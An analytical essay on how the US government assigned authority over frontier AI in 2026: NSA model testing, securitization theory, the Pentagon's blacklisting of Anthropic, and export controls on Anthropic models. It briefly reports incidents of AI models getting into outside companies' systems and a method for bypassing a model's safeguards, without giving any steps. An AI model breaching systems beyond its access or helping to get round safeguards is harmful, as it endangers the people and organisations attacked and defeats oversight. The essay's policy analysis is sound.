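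### Whether an intelligence agency should test models

Supporters of the NSA's role point mainly to its expertise. The Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House in June that the agency's skills and resources were critical for dealing with the weaknesses of leading models (Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*). He mentioned foreign governments that might steal the technology or corrupt training data. The NSA's director also heads the military's Cyber Command and oversees the security of classified networks, so the agency can both test a model and prepare defences against it. Its testers can presumably compare a model's attacks with those foreign hackers use, which a civilian laboratory could not easily do.

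Secrecy also has a purpose, because a detailed public report on which exploits a model can write would help attackers, at least until someone repaired the flaws.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It also criticises the lack of public criteria for choosing trusted partners. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already do secret work for the government and do not depend on AI companies for funding. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners, and the security agencies would still make the final decisions.

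This would make the testers more independent of the companies than of the government. The research centres depend on federal contracts, many from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they might hesitate to tell a sponsor that its threshold was wrong. The proposal would still be an improvement, because a second group of experts would at least see the tests.

OpenAI and others in the industry wanted a civilian agency to evaluate models and asked for CAISI to have a bigger role. This would suit the companies, because CAISI is easy to work with when no one is legally obliged to act on its findings. But the NSA also has interests. It breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, and it reportedly uses Mythos, so it might value an ability that a civilian tester would want the developer to remove.

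The two sides are closer than their argument over institutions suggests. In the same letter that praised the NSA, Budd asked the White House to let CAISI keep working alongside the agency and publish what it could, partly because CAISI's reports could help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. According to reports in June, the NSA's AI Security Center and CAISI were working together on evaluations. Most of the critics accept secret tests for hacking but object to those being the only tests.

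In August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but would not say which companies were taking part in the voluntary programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Earlier that month, a group of Democratic senators had asked the White House to explain how it was assessing models (MLex, 2026, *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment*).

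### Security talk as the cause

Securitization theory predicts that authority will go to whoever the audience trusts to deal with the threat. The NSA's role fits this well. Trump justified the order by citing "new national security considerations", made the test secret and gave an intelligence agency the final decision on which models it covers.

The timing fits securitization theory less well, because Lutnick had already described CAISI's work as a matter of national security in June 2025, and CAISI kept that work for almost a year afterward. The September accord is also hard to explain. Leaders who have persuaded people of a grave threat usually claim more power for the state, but Trump asked the companies to look after themselves.

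The administration also did not consistently present AI as a threat. On its official AI policy website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the White House states that "America is in a race for Super Intelligence" and advertises a competition for schoolchildren. Describing AI as a race can support a securitizing move if losing would endanger the nation's survival, but the White House promises the winner "a new golden age."

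Members of Congress are one plausible audience, and they accepted that there was a danger more readily than they accepted the new arrangements. Budd agreed that advanced models raised security concerns but wanted CAISI to resume publishing. In August another Republican senator, Jim Banks, cited recent incidents in which AI models had got into outside companies' systems and asked for more oversight of unreleased models (Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026)). Banks sent his questions to Bessent, so at least one senator already regarded the Treasury as the department to ask.

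The Paris School's version of the theory explains the NSA's behavior better, because it predicts that security professionals will extend their methods to new subjects without any dramatic speech. A request for access to every model is the kind of move Bigo would predict. This version explains the Treasury less well, because the Treasury's staff are not mainly security professionals.

### Agency mission as the cause

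When the alarm is about hacking, a president who wants the work done well has good reason to choose an agency whose job includes hacking. Agency mission therefore explains the NSA's role at least as well as security talk does, and it also explains why the test covers only hacking.

Agency mission should also explain CISA's place, but it does not easily do so. CISA already coordinates security advice for all 16 sectors of critical infrastructure, so the clearinghouse for software flaws would have suited its mission, but the Treasury was given that job. The Treasury has a long-standing duty to help protect banks, which may be why Bessent reacted to Mythos so quickly. But that duty hardly covers flaws in the software that runs hospitals or power stations.

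A lack of staff may have counted against CISA. Horizon reported in June that the agency had lost about a third of its workforce in a year and was on its third acting director. But understaffing cannot be the whole explanation, because the office that got the task force had been shrinking too. Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence until June, boasted of cutting its staff by 40%, and her acting successor, Bill Pulte, sent several dozen more officers back to their home agencies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An agency winning a struggle for jurisdiction would not normally be losing staff.

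The mission explanation was also developed mainly to account for what officials notice and how they work once they have a task. It may be more useful for predicting what happens next. If it is right, the NSA will get steadily better at measuring how well models hack, but will pay little attention to a model that behaves strangely for reasons unrelated to an attacker.

### The president and the people around him

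Many of the decisions make more sense as the work of a few people close to Trump. Burns lost the job because of a past employer. Sacks delayed the order, and Wiles reportedly pushed for the voluntary approach it finally took. The task force reports to Trump and Wiles, and the request that CAISI officials report to the White House would bring that body closer to them too.

The licence order for Anthropic's models shows how little the formal arrangements could matter. The Commerce Department issued it ten days after Trump gave the department only a consulting role on frontier models. Transformer attributes the decision to a "war of influence" among Sacks, Wiles, Bessent, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic shut it off, but the test results apparently had little effect. The officials *Politico* named as taking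 part in the discussions came from the White House, the Treasury and the Commerce Department, and none worked for the NSA.

Personal influence also explains the Treasury's new role better than its mission does. Bessent was among the most active officials on the issue from the start and kept a seat on the task force in October. Clayton had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and was new to running intelligence agencies. People familiar with the task force praised Clayton himself rather than his office, describing him to Gold as "hyper-competent and a problem-solver".

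Trump's attitude to the intelligence agencies is harder to reconcile with the NSA's role, since a president who distrusts these agencies might be expected to keep AI away from them. The Philadelphia Inquirer described how he has long been hostile to professional intelligence staff and dismissed their analysis. One possible explanation is that he trusts the people he appoints more than the organisations they lead. Critics quoted by The Washington Times (2026) have long argued that the intelligence director's office is especially open to pressure from the president. If they are right, the office's closeness to the White House may have been part of its appeal.

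This explanation relies heavily on anonymous sources, and it is easy to apply after the fact because gaining or losing a task is itself taken as proof of having gained or lost influence with the president. It would be stronger if it could predict something. If Clayton left for another post, the task force moving with him would show that the person mattered, while its passing to the next intelligence director would show that the office did.

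Even with that reservation, the influence of Trump and his aides explains more of these changes than either security talk or agency mission. This fits Kohl's finding that bureaucratic politics matters least when a president and top aides take a close interest in an issue.

### What the models could do

The simplest explanation is that the models became more dangerous and the government reacted. Mythos arrived in April, the order followed in June, and both concerned hacking. Without Mythos, Bessent would have had no reason to summon the bankers. Horizon likewise argues that the agencies that led in 2026 did so because AI had transformed cybersecurity in particular.

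But new abilities explain only why the government acted, not why it chose these agencies. The British government faced the same model, yet UK AISI tested Mythos Preview in April, published the results and remained the country's main body for testing frontier AI. Transformer notes that in their safety documents for Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6, the developers credit the British institute with finding several weaknesses and mention none found by CAISI. The contrast is limited because the British institute has also had an interim director from GCHQ, the British equivalent of the NSA, and works closely with the country's cyber defence agency. Still, the British case shows that a government could respond to Mythos without silencing its civilian testers.

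Greater danger also doesn't explain what CAISI's reports leave out. Findings on censorship in Chinese chatbots would not help anyone write an exploit, and an administration worried about China had reasons to publicise them.

A future alarm about biology would help distinguish between the explanations. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, expects AI to have a "Mythos moment" in biology, though many experts are sceptical. If abilities and missions decide who gets authority, the work should go to bodies that understand pathogens, such as the national laboratories and the health agencies, and CAISI's experience with biological tests should count in its favour. If personal influence decides, Bessent, Wiles and Clayton will probably be in charge again, regardless of their departments' expertise in biology.

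## Which exceptional measures become acceptable

Once an agency has authority over AI, it may take measures that people would normally refuse to accept. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde designed securitization theory to explain how governments get away with this. Applied to AI, their explanation has three premises:

1. Leaders present AI, or someone's use of it, as a matter of survival.
2. The audience whose support they need accepts this.
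3. Because it accepts the threat, the audience tolerates measures that it would otherwise refuse.

Researchers have a hard time showing that people accept an exceptional measure because they accept the threat, since this requires knowing what the audience would have done without the security talk. People may also put up with a measure because they like it for other reasons or have no way to stop it.

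### A Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study the security side of trade with China, put AI first among its annual recommendations. It asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. The defense secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in American defense purchasing, so a chipmaker with a rated order would have to fill it before other customers' orders.

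The commissioners relied mostly on a comparison with the race against Germany for the atomic bomb to suggest that survival was at stake. But they wrote mainly about leadership in a race, which a country can lose without ceasing to exist.

Congress was the audience the commissioners needed to persuade, and it has not created the programme, so the proposal can't be used to test whether people who accept a threat tolerate exceptional measures more readily. The programme would also have broken fewer rules than its name suggests. The Army ran the original Manhattan Project in secret and hid the cost from most members of Congress, whereas the commissioners asked for an open vote. A priority rating overrides a company's usual freedom to choose which customer to serve first, but the Defense Production Act has allowed such ratings since 1950. By the checklist for securitization, such a vote would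 have been ordinary politics. Exceptional measures might have come later, if officials had cited the urgency of the race to justify skipping safety tests.

### The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, went further in early 2026. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that lawmakers had not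 written surveillance law with AI in mind.

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it did not, he said, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. The label would classify Anthropic as a danger to national security, even though using the act would imply that it was essential.

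After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and accused it of "putting AMERICAN LIVES at risk". Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, and on 3 March he formally applied the label under two laws. According to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, no American company had received the label before.

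Congress passed one of those laws in 2010 to stop adversaries from sabotaging military computer systems. Before using it, the secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain the decision to Congress. The Pentagon's own rules also require a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence. In this case, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, gave the reasons in a four-page memo. Neither the memo nor the letters to Congress explained which less intrusive measures the Pentagon had considered.

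In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that Hegseth had violated the 2010 law, and the Pentagon conceded that it had made procedural errors. Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law did not allow Hegseth to ban contractors from unrelated business with the company. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, by the law firm Wiley, reports that government lawyers had already backed down on that point, telling the court that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the department.

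Another court disagreed about the second law, which dates from 2018. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports a 2–1 decision in September. The majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law covers. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

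So whether Hegseth broke any ordinary rule depends on the law and the court, but he did depart from ordinary practice. Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, points out that the Pentagon could have ended the relationship through normal procurement but chose a rarely used law instead. Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to pick another supplier.

The judges were an audience too, because the measure could not last without their approval. In April the appeals court had refused to suspend the label. It weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing the military's access to AI "during an active military conflict". The ruling is the best evidence in the American cases that a security argument can win tolerance for an unusual measure. But American judges usually defer to the military, so they might have reached the same result without the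 argument about American lives.

It is less clear that fear led to the measure. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes the appeals judges, who traced the label to a refusal by Anthropic, not to the discovery of a fault. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, White House officials were talking with Anthropic about cooperating on Mythos. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make an example of a critic. If Lin is right, officials chose the punishment first and then invoked "national security" so that they could use the law. Securitization theory assumes that leaders talk about survival to persuade an audience, but here the talk may have served mainly to meet a legal requirement.

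### Export controls on a model

The Commerce Department's licence order of June 2026 was the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models, according to the Associated Press in ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. An agency that wants a new rule normally publishes a draft and invites comments, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has regularly sent such letters to stop sales of chip technology to China. Skipping public comment was therefore not a breach in itself, and the order was unprecedented only in its breadth.

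The department may still have exceeded its powers, because it is not clear that using a model counts as receiving an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that under the export rules, a company that releases technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable types a request and reads the answer without seeing the model's weights or code. The department has said that potential access to technology alone does not count as a release, and it treats cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

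The rule on releases to foreigners inside the country excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can slowly work back from it to the source code. Officials could reply that foreigners might copy the model by distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. But it is hard to see why that possibility should make a chatbot's answers an export if the possibility of recovering source code doesn't make object code one. The department also relied on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, which does not explain a ban on Canadians.

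In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought the order had a plausible legal basis, and a better one than the Pentagon's label had. An answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might count as controlled technology even if access to the model does not. But he noted that in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill extending export controls to remote access; its members presumably doubted that existing law covered it.

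A company sued over the order on 23 June. A week later, the department lifted the restrictions after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), so the courts may never settle the question.

Officials used strong language but did not say that the country's survival was at stake. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, said the method for bypassing Fable's safeguards could make a cyberweapon work. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), an unnamed senior official blamed Anthropic's response to the government's concerns. Officials also did not try to persuade an audience beforehand. The letter was secret until Bloomberg published it four days later, and Anthropic obeyed it but rejected its reasons.

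The response also casts doubt on the premise that fear makes people tolerate exceptional measures. R Street, a free-market think tank, complained that the government had published no criteria, given no notice and singled out a company it disliked. Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Yet some critics objected more to how officials had used the power than to the power itself. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power only days before the letter arrived. Such critics would accept a fairly drastic measure if Congress passed it through ordinary legislation.

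### Fewer rules as the exception

The Pentagon and the Commerce Department both used security arguments to restrict a company. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that the exceptional measure can also be deregulation. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country has to give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Once leaders think national security depends on speed, a test that delays a model by three months looks like a danger. If leaders in rival countries reason the same way, each gives the other a reason to drop more safeguards.

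Part of the evidence comes from companies' March 2025 responses to the US government's request for advice on an AI action plan. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". It argued that state AI laws could weaken national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models, partly to protect national security. Amazon wrote that open markets and "technological dynamism" served the country's security best. Anthropic asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment, but also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly.

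These submissions show that companies used security to argue for lighter rules, but they are weaker evidence that the argument worked. The administration had already said that it wanted to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", so companies had good reason to write in those terms. They would probably have asked for lighter rules anyway. Abiri mentions that Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. A researcher could learn more by comparing what the same companies requested before and after they began talking about China.

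A proposed ten-year ban on state regulation of AI was a more direct test. Supporters warned that without it the United States would lose the race to China. The House passed the ban in May 2025, but the Senate, which had heard this security argument, voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

Abiri also doubts that deregulation brings the security its supporters promise. The performance gap between the best American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a country that drops its safeguards may lose its lead and still face the added danger. People who expect AI to improve itself very rapidly, as Aschenbrenner does, would answer that a lead of a few months could be decisive. The two sides disagree about how AI will develop, which past gaps cannot settle.

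Abiri finds a similar but more selective pattern in China. When officials finalised the rules on generative AI in 2023, they dropped the draft's requirement that companies get a licence in advance, but kept the security assessments and content controls. This gave more freedom to developers but not to people who wanted to criticise the government.

Whether any of this is exceptional depends on how governments do it. A president who revokes a predecessor's order is using an ordinary power. It would be more exceptional for officials to keep a safety standard for everything else but exempt AI from it. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that something like this is happening with military AI. They compare it with the work of Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who developed methods for measuring the risks of nuclear power. Starr proposed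 an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, similar to the risks of everyday life. He also thought engineers should estimate risks and society should decide how much risk to accept.

Khlaaf and Myers West point out that Americans set safety limits for nuclear technology during an arms race with the Soviet Union. They complain that AI developers now use a supposed race with China to argue for rapid military adoption before anyone has agreed on comparable limits. The nuclear example is a good answer to the claim that a country in a race has to give up safety standards. But a reactor has a fairly clear way of failing, whereas soldiers might use one language model for anything from translation to choosing targets. So the Pentagon would have to specify a use before anyone could say how often the model may fail at it.

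### Strong language and mild measures

Talk of national security does not reliably lead to exceptional measures. In 2026, it did not lead the American government to impose strict duties on AI companies. The president's June order made testing before release voluntary, and the September accord left companies largely to police themselves. Neither measure broke a rule, since companies had already been free to refuse tests.

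A securitization theorist could reply that acceptance makes exceptional measures possible without forcing leaders to use them. Abiri might add that light regulation is itself the exception. Each reply is reasonable, but together they make the theory impossible to refute, because both a shutdown and a voluntary scheme would confirm it. Before looking at what the government did, a researcher should name the normal rule that a measure would have to break to count as exceptional.

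A new duty is not necessarily an exceptional measure. Airlines have to report accidents and drug companies have to report serious side effects, though neither duty is treated as a matter of national survival.

People who talk about human extinction often ask for ordinary rules. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 extinction statement, helped to draft a California bill that would have required safety tests and made companies legally liable for catastrophes. Tests and liability are familiar tools, but the governor vetoed the bill despite the warning of catastrophe. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, describe the criticism, which may be right, that such bills draw attention away from harms that AI already causes.

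### Worry is not consent

Many Americans already accept that AI may threaten human survival. In a Quinnipiac poll in September 2026, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could do so. In an AP-NORC poll that October, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, and only 8% too slowly.

A politician could cite these figures in support of almost any policy, but someone who fears extinction might want a treaty or a pause, and might oppose a Manhattan Project for AI because it would hasten the outcome they fear. The answers about speed also fit poorly with a race. People give up nothing when they express concern to a pollster, whereas a measure like the June order took away their access to a tool they used. A person can be very worried about AI and still think the government should not blacklist a company over a contract dispute.

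A survey experiment could test whether security talk makes people more tolerant of exceptional measures. Researchers would describe one measure, such as a ban on foreign users, to everyone and tell a randomly chosen half that AI threatens the nation's survival. If that half supported the ban more, the researchers could attribute the difference to the warning. The result would apply only to the public, though, and in the American cases above, acceptance by members of Congress and judges mattered most.

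### When an exception might be justified

Even if security talk makes people accept exceptional measures, they may be wrong to accept them. Wæver generally preferred desecuritization, because leaders who invoke security can cut debate short and claim powers that are hard to take back. In their 1998 book, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde regarded security as a failure to deal with an issue through normal politics, though they accepted that it was sometimes unavoidable.

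Ending the June order only partly desecuritized the issue. When the Commerce Department first eased the restrictions, Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* noted that the decision did little to answer deeper questions about using export controls this way. To bring the issue back into ordinary politics, officials would have to say when they would restrict a model again and let others debate those conditions.

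Rita Floyd, in her book *The Morality of Security* (2019), takes a different view from Wæver. She thinks securitization is sometimes right, and borrows from the theory of just war to say when. In simplified form, a government may begin it only if five conditions hold:

1. There is a real threat to the survival of something, not just a belief in one.
2. The thing deserves protection because it helps people to meet their basic needs.
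3. The government sincerely intends to protect it.
4. The expected good is greater than the expected harm.
5. Exceptional measures are more likely to work than the alternatives.

Floyd also restricts how officials act afterwards. Their measures must suit the threat, do as little harm as possible and respect basic human rights.

The June order clearly meets only one condition, that the thing in danger deserves protection. Americans depend on hospitals, banks and power stations that hackers might attack. The threat to survival is doubtful, because Sacks described a grave weakness but Anthropic maintained that other public models could do the same. If Anthropic was right, the order also had little chance of working, because a foreign hacker could have used another model.

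Officials' sincerity is hard to judge. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon, which suggests a grudge. But the Commerce Department issued the order, and its staff lifted it within three weeks. According to Sacks, the government first asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model, and acted only when the company refused.

The order did considerable harm. Anthropic had to withdraw a model available to hundreds of millions of people, including programmers who used it to find and fix flaws. The company may also have lost the help of foreign employees in repairing the safeguards. But the government has not publicly identified an attack that the order prevented. On the public evidence, the order fails Floyd's test, though secret evidence of a much worse weakness could change that. Her conditions are therefore hard to apply in practice,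 since the officials who know most about a threat are often the ones who want to act.

### Whether ordinary politics is fast enough

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would rather governments handle AI through ordinary risk management, as they do with aircraft and medicines. Regulators in those fields deal with products that can kill people, but they publish their standards and weigh safety against other aims. Risk management also doesn't require an enemy, so governments can use it to deal with a faulty model as readily as with a hacker.

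One argument for exceptional measures is that ordinary politics may be too slow. The European Union took about three years to pass its AI Act. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, and by June it had released Fable, a limited version, to the public. If someone finds a way to turn a public model into a weapon, officials may have only hours to respond. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless presents this case for the June order. If officials thought foreigners could unlock dangerous abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and argue about the technical details later.

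But ordinary regulators can also act quickly if lawmakers have given them the power in advance. In March 2019 the American aviation regulator used existing powers to ground the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second fatal crash. Boeing knew which authority it had to satisfy before the aircraft could fly again.

Aviation regulators have a detailed and widely accepted idea of what makes an aircraft safe to fly, but AI regulators have no equivalent. Anthropic says that people can bypass every safeguard in the industry in some narrow way. If the government shut off a model whenever this happened, it would have to shut off all of them. If it waited for a bypass that unlocked nearly all of a model's dangerous abilities, it might act too late. Lawmakers would have to choose a threshold in between, and technical experts disagree about how much harm a given bypass makes possible.

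Rozenshtein wants Congress to decide when the government may switch off a model and by what process. Just Security warned in June that the Commerce Department might have to keep sending private letters to individual companies unless the government was willing to consider broader safety rules.
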